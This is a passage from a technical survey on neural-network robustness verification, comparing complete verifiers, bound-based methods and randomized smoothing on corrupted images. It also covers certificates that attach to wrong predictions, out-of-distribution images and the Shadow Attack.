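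Some researchers leave timeouts out of their statistics. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which runs alpha-beta-CROWN with 45 seconds of branch and bound per query, does so for its robustness results. This is defensible there because only about 1% of the main MNIST and CIFAR-10 queries timed out, although 5% did on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task. In the invented count, leaving out timeouts would give 60 of 97 clean images and 41 of 93 corrupted ones, a drop of 29%, which happens to be close to the true 27%. But the calculation assumes that unanswered queries resemble answered ones, and queries that time out are by definition the hard ones.

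### Why the smoothing figures stay outside the chain

The chain holds separately for each classifier. Sun and colleagues certified the smoothed classifier G, whereas a complete verifier certifies the underlying network F, and no inequality connects the chain for G to the chain for F.

Exact robust accuracy can be higher for F or for G, as two small cases with one input number and two classes show. In the first, F is right everywhere except between 0.50 and 0.51. F is not robust at 0 for ε = 1, because the ball around 0 contains that interval. With noise of standard deviation 1, fewer than 0.4% of the noisy copies land in the interval wherever the input lies, so the vote G is right everywhere. In the second case, F is right only between −1.1 and 1.1, so it is robust at 0 for ε = 1. With noise of standard deviation 2, only about 42% of the noisy copies of 0 stay in that range, so G misclassifies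 0.

A complete verifier can't take the smoothed classifier G as its input because, as Li and colleagues note, nobody can compute G exactly. It could run on the base classifier F alone, but that would measure the robustness of a classifier that the smoothing experiments never certified. The radius that smoothed classifiers lose in fog is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the loss a complete verifier would find.

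The CROWN-IBP test in the supplement to the 2022 paper does concern the network itself, but its figures of 39.1% on clean images and 24.9% on low-frequency corruptions are only lower bounds on exact robust accuracy. They are consistent with an exact value of, say, 45% on both sets, with the whole drop due to looser bounds on the corrupted images. Showing that exact robust accuracy fell requires an upper bound below 39.1% on the corrupted images. Plain accuracy or accuracy under attack could provide one, but the supplement reports neither for this network.

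### What only an experiment can settle

The chain contains no term for the type of corruption, so we can't use it to predict whether a complete verifier would lose more on fog than on pixelation. The pattern that Sun and colleagues found across frequencies may or may not reappear in plain accuracy and the number of counterexamples. We also can't deduce by logic whether bounds loosen or timeouts become more frequent on corrupted images.

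Measurements on clean digits suggest where to look. Tjeng and colleagues compared verification times at radius 0.1 for networks of different sizes and training methods:

| Network | Neurons | Unstable neurons per image | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained with linear relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small, adversarially trained | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Large, trained with linear relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |

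The large network has ten times as many neurons as the small adversarially trained one, yet the verifier took about a third as long on it. Verification time depends much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number. It also depends on how many rival classes the verifier can rule out early because their scores can never be the highest, which averaged 6.6 and 3.1 for the two small networks.

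Both quantities depend on the image as well as the network, so a corruption can change them while the network stays the same. If fog brings the class scores closer together, the verifier can rule out fewer rivals early and has more work to do. Closer scores may also make counterexamples easier to find, and a counterexample ends the query at once. Some corruptions push pixels to the top of the brightness scale. If the verifier restricts the ball to valid images, as that of Tjeng and colleagues does, a white pixel can only get darker. Its range is then half as wide as usual, which can only help a proof. These effects can make verification harder or easier, and their balance may differ between corruptions.

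## Testing a complete verifier on corrupted data

A literature search in October 2026 found no study that ran a complete verifier on corrupted test images and reported certified accuracy. One may still exist, because a search can easily miss a small experiment in an appendix. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, reviewed earlier work on robustness under distribution shift, and for certified robustness under corruptions they named only Sun and colleagues. (The first author is not the Li of the survey that Sun and colleagues cited.)

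Some papers come close to testing a complete verifier on corrupted data. The verifier in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) starts from a correctly classified clean image, not a corrupted one, and covers a set of shifted versions of it. The verification competition's benchmark of sheared digits takes the same approach, and a generative model produces its images, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) applies alpha-beta-CROWN to networks trained on NASA pictures of Mars, some of which show frost, but the frost is what the networks have to recognise rather than a corruption.

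In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used a complete verifier to compare training and test images. For each image, they searched for the critical ε, the largest radius at which the prediction provably stays correct. For 12 networks that classify digits, they found no significant difference between the two sets. Both sets come from the same source, so the result doesn't show how fog affects verified radii. It is still a useful baseline, since the radii did not shrink significantly merely because the images were not used in training.

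### Plain accuracy of networks trained for certification

Mao and colleagues measured only plain accuracy on the corrupted images and reported it as a fraction of accuracy on clean images. Networks trained for certification usually kept a larger fraction than networks with standard training, on both photographs and digits.

On digits, certified training did especially well on "canny edges", which replaces a digit with its outline, while adversarial training did better when the corruption added a stripe. The radius used in training made little difference. Where certified training did badly, adversarial training usually did no better than standard training. Mao and colleagues suspect that some corruptions conflict with robustness to small changes.

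The failure on brightness fits the pattern that Mao and colleagues report for digits and photographs, with gains on blur, noise and pixelation and weakness on brightness and contrast. They explain that training for robustness stabilises the network close to the original images, and that a global change moves the image too far away. That can't be the whole explanation, because a visible blur also changes the pixels along the edge of a stroke by more than the training radius. Perhaps it matters more that a blur leaves most of a digit's background unchanged, while a change of brightness affects all of it.

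These fractions can already prove something about complete verification, because a loss of exact robust accuracy is certain once plain accuracy on the corrupted images falls below certified accuracy on the clean ones. Dividing clean certified accuracy by clean plain accuracy gives the fraction at which this happens. For the MTL-IBP networks:

| Dataset and radius | Plain accuracy, clean | Certified accuracy, clean | Loss certain if fraction kept is below |
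|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.18% | 98.37% | 0.992 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74% | 93.90% | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 0.817 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 0.652 |

On digits at radius 0.3, a corruption that removes only 5% of the network's clean accuracy guarantees that a complete verifier would certify fewer images than on clean data, however long it ran. If brightness lowers accuracy by at least that much, the published chart is enough to settle the 2021 expectation for bright digits. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a corruption would have to remove more than a third of the network's correct predictions for the same guarantee, and most corruptions are probably too mild for that. Photographs therefore need a tighter upper limit on how many images a complete verifier could certify, which attacks can supply.

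### Robustness under attack

Li, Wang and colleagues attacked 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained, on shifted test data. For the CIFAR-10 networks, this data consisted of the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at five severities, plus four test sets that other people had collected or assembled differently. Each network had to be attacked 80 times, once on clean data and 79 times on shifted data. AutoAttack, the usual set of strong attacks, would have taken too long, so they used MM5, which is about 32 times faster and gives similar results. Each network's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the accuracy that any sound verifier can certify for the same network, images and radius.

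Accuracy under attack fell by 18 percentage points on average on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by 20 points for Euclidean balls of radius 0.5 and by 27 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The loss varied widely between corruptions: on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was 32 points for contrast and 30 for fog, but only 12 for impulse noise, 9 for Gaussian noise and 8 for shot noise. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern for smoothed classifiers, although the networks here use no smoothing and the radius limits each pixel separately.

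The published leaderboard makes it possible to separate wrong predictions from new counterexamples. The table gives results for three of its networks at 8/255, as percentages of the test images. "Shifted" is the mean of the average over the corruptions and the average over the four other test sets.

| Measure | BDM (rank 1) | TRADES (rank 76) | FBF (rank 111) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy, clean | 93.2 | 84.9 | 83.3 |
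| Plain accuracy, shifted | 76.0 | 66.5 | 64.9 |
| Accuracy under attack, clean | 70.7 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| Accuracy under attack, shifted | 44.4 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| Correct but broken by the attack, clean | 22.5 | 32.3 | 40.0 |
| Correct but broken by the attack, shifted | 31.6 | 34.9 | 39.6 |

On corrupted data, the best network's accuracy under attack is 26.3 points lower than on clean data. Wrong predictions account for 17.2 of those points, and the other 9.1 come from images the network still classifies correctly but that now have a counterexample nearby. For the weakest network, wrong predictions account for the whole loss. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that more robust networks lose more under shift. That is true in points, but the best network loses a smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack (37%) than TRADES (40%) or FBF (42%).

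These numbers don't prove that exact robust accuracy fell, because the clean figures are also upper limits. A complete verifier could provide a lower limit on clean images, but it would prove almost no images robust on networks of this kind and size. Still, if the best network had lost no robustness, the attack would have missed counterexamples for at least 26 of every 100 clean images. Even the weaker attack that Tjeng and colleagues used on digits missed no more than about 10 in 100. A loss of robustness is therefore a far more likely explanation.

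Robustness on clean images does not predict robustness on corrupted images reliably enough to replace testing. For most shifts, Li, Wang and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between the two, and the fitted line explained over 90% of the variation between networks. But when they extended the lines to a hypothetical network with perfect clean robustness, its predicted robustness averaged only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 data at 8/255 and 43% on ImageNet. For fog on ImageNet, ten more points of clean robustness go with about one more point under fog. The relation is weakest for noise, fog and contrast, and two of these three are the corruptions that matter most here. Individual networks can also fall far off the line. HAT, one method, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9 points, and dropped from rank 22 to 57 overall.

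The linear relation also requires the same measure on clean and shifted data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack on clean images did not predict plain accuracy on shifted images. Mao and colleagues found weak agreement between certified accuracy on clean images and plain accuracy under corruption, which therefore leaves open whether the networks with the most certificates on clean images would also keep the most in fog. An earlier analysis in RobustBench also found a linear relation, but it covered only three shifts and 39 networks of two related designs, according to the OODRobustBench project page.

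Networks built to withstand corruption do not help a verifier. CARD-Deck, first on RobustBench's leaderboard for common corruptions, classified 83.5% of the shifted images correctly, more than any network in the table above. Under attack, its accuracy was 1.0% on clean data and 0.5% on shifted data. Sun and colleagues had cited strong networks from that leaderboard as evidence that corrupted images are not too difficult, but CARD-Deck recognises most of these images and still has a counterexample next to nearly every one.

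### How to run the test

Given the attack results, complete verifiers will probably certify fewer images in fog. The results don't show how many fewer, or how much an incomplete method would add to the loss. The following test would measure both.

1. Choose one trained network and use it with every method. The complete verifier should be able to decide nearly all clean images, since otherwise there is no reliable clean figure to compare with. Two of the networks that Mao and colleagues released make a good pair. On the one trained with MTL-IBP, the complete verifier certifies far more than the incomplete ones, and on the one trained with plain IBP, it adds very little.
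2. Choose the corruptions and severities before running anything. Fog, contrast, brightness, one blur and one kind of noise would cover the patterns seen so far. One severity is too few. According to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), a network's advantage under one degree of shift can vanish when the shift gets only slightly stronger.
3. Fix ε in pixel units, and give the attack and both verifiers the same ball, cut off at the limits of valid pixel values. Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks expect normalised images, which means dividing each pixel value by a standard deviation of about 0.25. A radius of 2/255 then becomes roughly 8/255. A verifier that receives 2/255 in normalised units will check a ball with a quarter of the intended radius.
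4. Draw images at random from the test set and use the same ones in clean and corrupted form. In the CIFAR-10-C files, image number i at severity s is at position 10,000 × (s − 1) + i.
5. Run the network and set the misclassified images aside.
6. Attack the rest. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, made AutoAttack the standard for comparing defences. A cheaper choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that lowers the margin and pulls it back into the ball when it leaves. Wang and colleagues did not run verifiers at all on images that a 200-step PGD attack could break.
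7. Run an incomplete verifier on the surviving images, then a complete verifier on those that the incomplete one failed to prove.
8. Report the misclassified, refuted, proved and undecided images separately, and split the proved ones by the method that proved them.

Running only an incomplete verifier after step 6 gives a range for exact robust accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives such a range for clean CIFAR-10, with CROWN providing the lower bound and accuracy under attack the upper bound. For networks like the one trained with MTL-IBP, the range is so wide that a large change in exact robust accuracy could go undetected.

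The earlier figures for the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 already provide such a report for clean images: 21.2% misclassified, 11.1% refuted, 23.3% proved by CROWN-IBP, a further 41.1% proved by MN-BaB, and 3.3% undecided. The same five numbers are missing for each corruption.

A fixed radius gives only a yes or no for each image. To see whether radii shrink, as they do for smoothed classifiers, one can look for each image's critical ε. Bosman and colleagues run queries at several radii in parallel and stop any query whose answer already follows from another. For example, if the verifier proves robustness at 4/255, the query at 2/255 can be stopped. They offer a Python package for this. The method multiplies the compute needed, however, and they found that complete verification took too much compute to give dependable distributions on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs. The method should be practical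 for digits.

### What it costs

The total running time is at most the number of images times corruptions times severities times the time limit per query. With 1,000 images, all 15 corruptions, five severities and a limit of 1,000 seconds, that is 75 million seconds, or about 870 days on one machine. With 200 images, five corruptions, two severities and the same time limit, it is 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. Verifying the same images without corruption adds at most 12 days to the larger design and about two to the smaller.

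Real costs should be much lower, since most queries end early. The 75 hours that Mao and colleagues needed for the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 come to 27 seconds per clean image. If corrupted images took equally long, the larger design would take 23 days and the smaller one 15 hours. Other published times lead to similar estimates:

| Network and test | Seconds per clean image | Time for a corrupted version |
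|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 27 | 23 days for 75,000 images |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.6 | 5 days for 75,000 images |
| MTL-IBP, MNIST, 0.1 | 0.7 | 28 hours for all of MNIST-C |
| MTL-IBP, MNIST, 0.3 | 4.4 | 8 days for all of MNIST-C |

MNIST-C has 150,000 images, 10,000 for each of its 15 corruptions. A complete verifier could check them all at radius 0.1 in little more than a day on one graphics card, so computing time doesn't explain why nobody seems to have done this for digits.

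Older tools would also be sufficient for a small network that classifies photographs. Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 22 seconds per image to verify one convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. They narrowed the range for its robust accuracy from 46.4–51.8% to 49.8–50.2%. With a range this narrow on clean images, even a small loss of robust accuracy on foggy images would be detectable.

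The estimates assume that corrupted images are no harder to verify than clean ones, and a few undecided queries can make them too low. If the share of queries that reach the 1,000-second limit rose by seven percentage points, the average time would grow by 70 seconds. The total for the first row of the table would be about 84 days instead of 23. A pilot run on 50 foggy images would show whether to expect such an increase.

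### What can go wrong

Small samples are the most common weakness. With 200 images and a certified accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about seven points either way at the 95% confidence level. Testing the same images in clean and corrupted form reduces the margin on the difference, because only images whose certification status changes affect the comparison. Suppose a verifier certifies 80 of 200 images in both forms, 40 only when clean and 10 only when foggy. Certified accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, a drop of 15 points with a margin of about 6.6. The margin would be 9.7 if the clean and foggy images came from two separate samples of 200. With 1,000 images in the same proportions, the paired margin shrinks to about three.

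The choice of images can also create a drop. In the full sample, the number of certified images falls from 120 when clean to 90 in fog, a loss of a quarter. Verifying the foggy versions of only the 120 images certified when clean takes less computation, but it shows a loss of a third, because 80 of them remain certified. This smaller sample leaves out the 10 images that were certified only in fog, so it can only reveal losses. Restricting the sample to images that the network classifies correctly when clean has a similar effect.

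Counting undecided queries as failures can also create or hide a drop, and the risk is greatest for networks with many undecided queries. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN leaves 0% of images undecided for a residual network on CIFAR-10, 18.5% for an adversarially trained convolutional network on the same data, and 51% for a digit network called 6×500.

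"Undecided" also covers more than timeouts. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, 328 clean images remained undecided. At the limit of 1,000 seconds each, they would have taken 328,000 seconds, but the whole test set took 270,000 (75 hours). Unless some queries ran in parallel, some of these must have ended before the limit. Bosman and colleagues mention running out of memory as another cause of missing answers. More time cannot help with such a query, so the report should list it separately from timeouts.

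Verifiers can be compared fairly only on the same network. The CROWN-IBP experiment in Sun and colleagues' supplement used the same network design as the smoothing experiment but trained the networks differently, so differences between the two rows combine the effects of the verifier and the training. Even the random seed can matter, as the title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* indicates. Mao and colleagues saw much less variation, with a standard deviation in certified accuracy of 0.1 to 0.7 points, depending on the training method, over three seeds on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The difference may come from the training methods, and reusing one network for all verifiers avoids the problem with no extra work.

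Smoothing is hard to include for the same reason. Mao and colleagues compare their networks with a recent smoothing method, adaptive randomized smoothing, at the same limit per pixel. At 2/255, smoothing certified at most 52% of the CIFAR-10 images, against 64% for the MTL-IBP network. At 8/255, it certified at most 15%, against 35%. One could add smoothing to a test on corrupted images at 2/255 and compare how much of its clean certified accuracy each system keeps, but that would compare two whole systems rather than two verifiers.

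### Errors in the verifier and around it

Rounding can make a verifier issue false certificates, which can hide a loss of robustness. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) exploits this by using an attack to find a misclassified image close to each test image. It then sets the verifier's radius to the distance between the two, so the counterexample lies on the edge of the ball. A correct verifier must never certify that radius.

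Using Euclidean balls and a tiny network that distinguishes zeros from ones, beta-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images (2.6%). A mixed-integer verifier did worse on two digit-recognition networks with 100 hidden neurons. It certified 5,108 of 8,406 attacked images (61%) on the first and 1,531 of 9,671 (16%) on the second.

These rates don't apply to an ordinary test, where the radius is the same for all images and few will have their nearest counterexample within a rounding error of it. But the experiment does show that a certificate is least reliable when the smallest margin in the ball is almost zero. If fog brings the class scores closer together, such cases could be more common on corrupted images, though nobody seems to have counted them. A tester can require a small minimum margin, instead of accepting any positive one, and report how many images lose their certificate. Another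 check is to rerun a sample in 64-bit precision, which alpha-beta-CROWN supports as well as 32-bit. PyRAT also competes in the annual contest, and its developers describe its bounds as sound even with rounding.

Counterexamples need checking too. In the 2025 competition, some verifiers omitted the network outputs for their counterexamples or gave outputs that differed from those of onnxruntime, a common program for running exported networks, so Kaulen and colleagues relied on onnxruntime alone. A test on corrupted images should check counterexamples with the program that will run the network in use.

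Other errors arise before the verifier starts. A corruption program calculates with fractions, but image files usually store 256 brightness levels, so saving a foggy picture can move each pixel by up to 0.5/255. A certificate with a radius of 2/255 around the unrounded picture therefore guarantees a radius of only 1.5/255 around the saved one. The network can also change between verification and use. Many networks, including those of Mao and colleagues, rescale their internal signals with averages fixed after training. If the software recalculates these averages on a batch of foggy images, it classifies them with a different network from the one the verifier examined.

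### Results that would confirm or refute the expectation

As in the invented count of the previous section, undecided queries turn each exact robust accuracy into a range. The comparison between clean and corrupted images then has a limited number of outcomes:

| Result for one network, corruption and radius | Meaning for the 2021 expectation |
|---|---|
| The corrupted range lies wholly below the clean range | Confirmed, because no verifier could have avoided the loss |
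| The ranges overlap, and the number of undecided images rises | Open, although the verifier is brittle in practice at this time limit |
| The corrupted range lies at or above the clean range | Refuted for this case |
| The incomplete verifier loses many certificates, and the complete verifier hardly any | Refuted for this case, because the loss comes from loose bounds |

The differences must exceed the margin of error. With ten or more combinations of corruption and severity, one or two differences could exceed it by chance, so a surprising result for a single combination needs to be checked on a second sample of images.

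How large a drop counts as brittle is a matter of judgement, and the researcher should decide it before seeing the results. For scale, smoothed classifiers lost about a fifth of their average certified radius over all corruptions and more than half in fog. If a complete verifier's certified accuracy fell by 2% in fog, the expectation would be technically correct but of little practical interest, whereas a fall by half would make the brittleness of complete verification comparable to that of smoothing.

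A stronger expectation is that certificates suffer more than predictions do. This can be tested by comparing the relative drop in exact robust accuracy with the relative drop in plain accuracy. Suppose that fog lowers plain accuracy from 80% to 60% and exact robust accuracy from 60% to 45%. Both fall by a quarter, so the remaining correct predictions are as robust as before. If exact robust accuracy fell to 30% instead, correct predictions would also have become easier to overturn. The attack results suggest the second pattern for the best network, which under shift lost 18% of its plain accuracy and 37% of its accuracy under attack.

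To test whether the frequency pattern carries over, the researcher would compare fog and contrast with noise and pixelation on the same network. If the losses were about equal, complete verification would still be brittle, but for a different reason than the one Sun and colleagues gave for smoothing.

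## Certificates for wrong predictions

The test in the previous section needs the true label of every image, but on live camera images a verifier can only check the network's own prediction. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* formally defines a certified radius as complete if every larger ball around the image contains an input with a different prediction. This definition can be used on live images because it doesn't depend on the correct class.

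Definitions that do use the correct class help little in deployment. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) notes that it is unclear how to certify such a property on unlabelled inputs. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which studies networks that classify every pixel of an image, adds that most certification methods estimate worst-case accuracy and so need labels. It proposes a label-free measure of stability, based on groups of pixels in which more than a chosen share of the predictions cannot change under a given attack budget.

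A label-free certificate may therefore belong to a wrong prediction, which is one of the three meanings that "brittleness" can have.

### Certificates as a sign of correctness

Wrong predictions should be harder to certify than right ones, because a network tends to make mistakes on images close to the boundary between two classes. Consistent with this, *RAT* (2025) reports smaller robust radii for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones on several networks and datasets. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) found the same on a small digit-recognition network, for both exact radii and an incomplete verifier's approximate radii. On larger convolutional networks, complete verifiers could hardly compute exact radii in reasonable time. Approximate radii still separated right from wrong predictions, but they barely distinguished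 valid images from those altered by FGSM, an attack that takes a single large step.

Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, examined whether certificates still distinguish correct from incorrect predictions on corrupted images. They trained four small networks on the first ten classes of a German traffic sign dataset. Two were fully connected, with 210 and 610 neurons. The other two shared a convolutional design with 4,852 neurons, and one of these was adversarially trained with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. They verified the networks with GPUPoly, an incomplete method that computes linear relaxations on graphics cards, and gave it the network's prediction instead of the true label.

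At each of 400 radii, Franco and colleagues recorded the share of correct predictions and the share of wrong predictions that GPUPoly certified. The area under the curve (AUC) of one share plotted against the other measures how well certification separates the two groups. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction keeps its certificate up to a larger radius than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 100 means perfect separation, and 50 is no better than random guessing.

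On unaltered signs, correct and wrong predictions were well separated. Franco and colleagues give the example of a radius that reduces the accepted correct predictions from about 90% of all images to 80%, and the accepted wrong ones from 8% to 2%. The share of errors among accepted predictions therefore falls from about 8% to 2.4%.

They then blurred the 4,800 test signs, rotated them by up to 30 degrees either way, or shrank them to between a tenth of their size and full size. Each cell gives the AUC followed by plain accuracy, both in percent:

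| Network | Unaltered | Blurred | Rotated | Shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, adversarial | 87.7 / 90.8 | 82.4 / 85.7 | 77.2 / 71.9 | 54.4 / 38.6 |
| Convolutional, standard | 85.7 / 92.7 | 79.7 / 91.7 | 69.0 / 63.8 | 50.9 / 38.6 |
| 610 neurons | 75.8 / 85.4 | 69.3 / 80.2 | 66.5 / 59.7 | 49.6 / 24.9 |
| 210 neurons | 81.4 / 84.8 | 66.9 / 77.9 | 70.4 / 59.0 | 53.1 / 27.4 |

On the shrunken signs, a certificate is almost no indication of whether the prediction is right. Franco and colleagues conclude that the AUC falls along with accuracy. This is broadly true, but the relationship is loose. Blur lowered the standard convolutional network's accuracy by one point and its AUC by six. The smallest network had a higher AUC on rotated signs than on blurred ones, although it classified far fewer of the rotated signs correctly. Accuracy on corrupted images is therefore an unreliable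 guide to how far to trust the certificates.

Corruption would raise the share of certificates that belong to wrong predictions even if the separation between correct and wrong predictions stayed the same. Suppose a verifier certifies 80% of the correct predictions and 25% of the wrong ones. At 90.8% accuracy, about 3% of its certificates belong to wrong predictions. At 38.6% accuracy, about 33% do, only because there are more wrong predictions to certify. If the separation also disappears, as it did on the shrunken signs, about 61% of the certificates belong to wrong predictions, which matches the overall error rate.

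### Images that belong to no class

Traffic-sign networks may also receive images that don't show traffic signs. Every prediction on such a foreign image is wrong, so any certificate for it is misleading. Franco and colleagues tested whether the size of the certified radius can be used to detect foreign images. They trained a larger convolutional network on all 43 sign classes and gave it object photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and house numbers from SVHN.

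They compared GPUPoly with four standard OOD detectors. A detector of this kind assigns each image a familiarity score and rejects the image if the score is below a threshold. One of them uses the softmax confidence, which is the probability that the network assigns to its top class. Another, the Mahalanobis detector, measures how far the network's internal representation of the image lies from those of the training images. The AUC now measures how well the radius or the score separates familiar signs from foreign images:

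| Training method | Foreign images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 18.9 |
| Outlier exposure | SVHN | 97.7 | 97.3 | 34.2 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | CIFAR-10 | 58.1 | 73.8 | 55.4 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | SVHN | 83.7 | 89.0 | 70.3 |
| Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10 | 61.6 | 65.6 | 60.4 |
| Gaussian noise | SVHN | 83.5 | 88.2 | 72.0 |

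Outlier exposure adds unrelated pictures, here crops from ImageNet, to the training set and trains the network to be unsure about them. Its AUC of 18.9 is much worse than chance. A randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photograph has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen sign about four times out of five. At the radius where 95% of the signs still had a certificate, 99.3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also had one.

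Franco and colleagues suggest that outlier exposure makes the network's response to signs irregular, which hinders proofs, and its response to foreign images smoother. There may also be a simpler reason. The training pushes the scores of all 43 classes close together on foreign images, and a certificate requires only that the top class stay on top, however small its lead. If the scores hardly change within the ball, the top class can keep even a tiny lead. The softmax detector rejects the same image because the lead is tiny. This would explain why the detectors work best on the network whose certificates are most misleading.

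The result is less extreme on handwritten digits. With letters, Japanese characters or clothing as the foreign images, the AUC of the certified radius ranged from 78 to 94 and was sometimes higher than that of a standard detector. Small differences mean little, because Franco and colleagues ran GPUPoly on only the first 1,000 test images of each set and the detectors on all of them. The sign networks were also weak by current standards, with 81–84% accuracy on clean signs.

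### Far from the training data

Franco and colleagues also prove that some wrong predictions must receive certificates. Their theorem builds on *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018).

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. Hein and colleagues show that, for an input x and a growing number α, the point αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. This is because αx moves away from the origin in a straight line, which cannot return to a convex region after leaving it, and there are only finitely many regions.

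In that last region, the score of class k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed numbers for the region. The class with the largest v_k · x gains on all the others as α grows, and its softmax confidence approaches 100%. This works for almost every direction, the exceptions being those in which two classes tie exactly.

To turn this into a statement about certificates, consider every input within ε of αx. Anywhere in this ball, the lead of class k over a rival t is at least

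α(v_k − v_t) · x + (a_k − a_t) − ε‖v_k − v_t‖₁,

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. Only the first term depends on α, and it grows without limit, so for large enough α the lead is positive throughout the ball. The ball must also lie entirely inside the region. For almost every direction it eventually does, because the distance from αx to the region's sides grows in proportion to α as well. Almost every direction therefore leads to inputs that a verifier can certify at any radius one likes, whatever the network happens to predict there. Franco and colleagues followed one input outwards and found that its certified radius grew in proportion to α.

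The three-neuron example network shows this at x = 8 with ε = 1, assuming as before that the true class has not changed. All three neurons are active throughout the ball, which runs from 7 to 9, so the margin of the true class is 3.6 − x and lies between −5.4 and −3.4. The wrong class therefore wins everywhere in the ball, and a verifier that receives the network's own prediction correctly certifies it.

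The wrong prediction at 8 also has a larger certified radius than the right prediction at the clean input 0. The prediction changes at 3.6, which is 4.4 away from 8 but only 3.6 away from 0. If the margin is the difference between the two class scores, the softmax confidence is about 99% in the wrong answer at 8 and about 65% in the right answer at 0. A user who relied on certified radius or confidence would trust the wrong prediction more than the right one.

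### The limit of the theorem

Images cannot lie arbitrarily far out, because pixel values run from 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues and Franco and colleagues both say that this keeps the theorem from applying directly to images. Any two valid images differ by at most 1 in each pixel value, and fog, blur and rotation all keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains on valid images. They multiplied random noise images by the smallest α at which the network became 99.9% confident. For ordinary networks, the median α was 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10, which pushed pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1. After they clipped the values back to this range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7–99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset. At α = 8.1, clipping sets almost nine tenths of the pixel values to the maximum, leaving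 a nearly white image with some dark specks. Such images are valid inputs, but a camera is unlikely to produce them, and high confidence on one image does not certify the prediction for nearby images.

Franco and colleagues think their result for the network trained with outlier exposure confirms the theorem. That is doubtful, because the adversarially trained networks received the same photographs in the same pixel range and showed no such reversal. The evidence about corrupted images is the measured AUC on blurred, rotated and shrunken signs, and the theorem adds little to it.

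### Images built to carry a false assurance

An attacker can deliberately search for certified errors. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which changes an image by much more than the certified radius but keeps the change inconspicuous. The attack searches for a change that makes the network strongly predict a wrong class, and it penalises changes that differ between neighbouring pixels, shift the average colour a lot or affect red, green and blue unequally. The result usually looks like soft shading across the picture.

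Against randomized smoothing, the attack averages its objective over 400 noisy copies of an image so that most copies get the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, the altered images had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. The attack was weaker on ImageNet, where the altered images had smaller radii than natural ones at the two higher noise levels, but Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet.

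They also attacked 34 CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, by optimising the verifier's own bound in favour of a wrong class. Converted from their error rates, the mean results in percent are:

| Radius and networks | Natural images: right and certified | Altered images: wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, nine small | 42.5 | 46.1 |
| 2/255, eight large | 46.1 | 50.2 |
| 8/255, nine small | 27.9 | 33.1 |
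| 8/255, eight large | 28.8 | 32.7 |

The paper's text gives the attack a success rate of roughly 15% at 2/255, which does not fit these figures. The altered images received certificates for wrong labels more often than natural images received them for right ones. As Ghiasi and colleagues stress, the certificates are technically correct, because no image within the radius has a different prediction.

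Such a certificate still rules out one cause of the error. If the prediction is constant within ε, no attacker produced this image by changing a correctly classified one by ε or less. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certification on similar grounds. They consider resistance to small changes a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and argue that certificates end the cycle in which attackers break each new defence. Ghiasi and colleagues' results are compatible with both claims, since their attack makes large changes.

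### Why a complete verifier cannot help

Given enough time and no rounding errors, a complete verifier certifies every image that a sound, deterministic incomplete verifier certifies on the same network and ball. Every misleading certificate that GPUPoly issued for a traffic-sign network, or CROWN-IBP for a Shadow Attack image, would remain. (The argument doesn't extend to randomized smoothing, which certifies a different classifier.)

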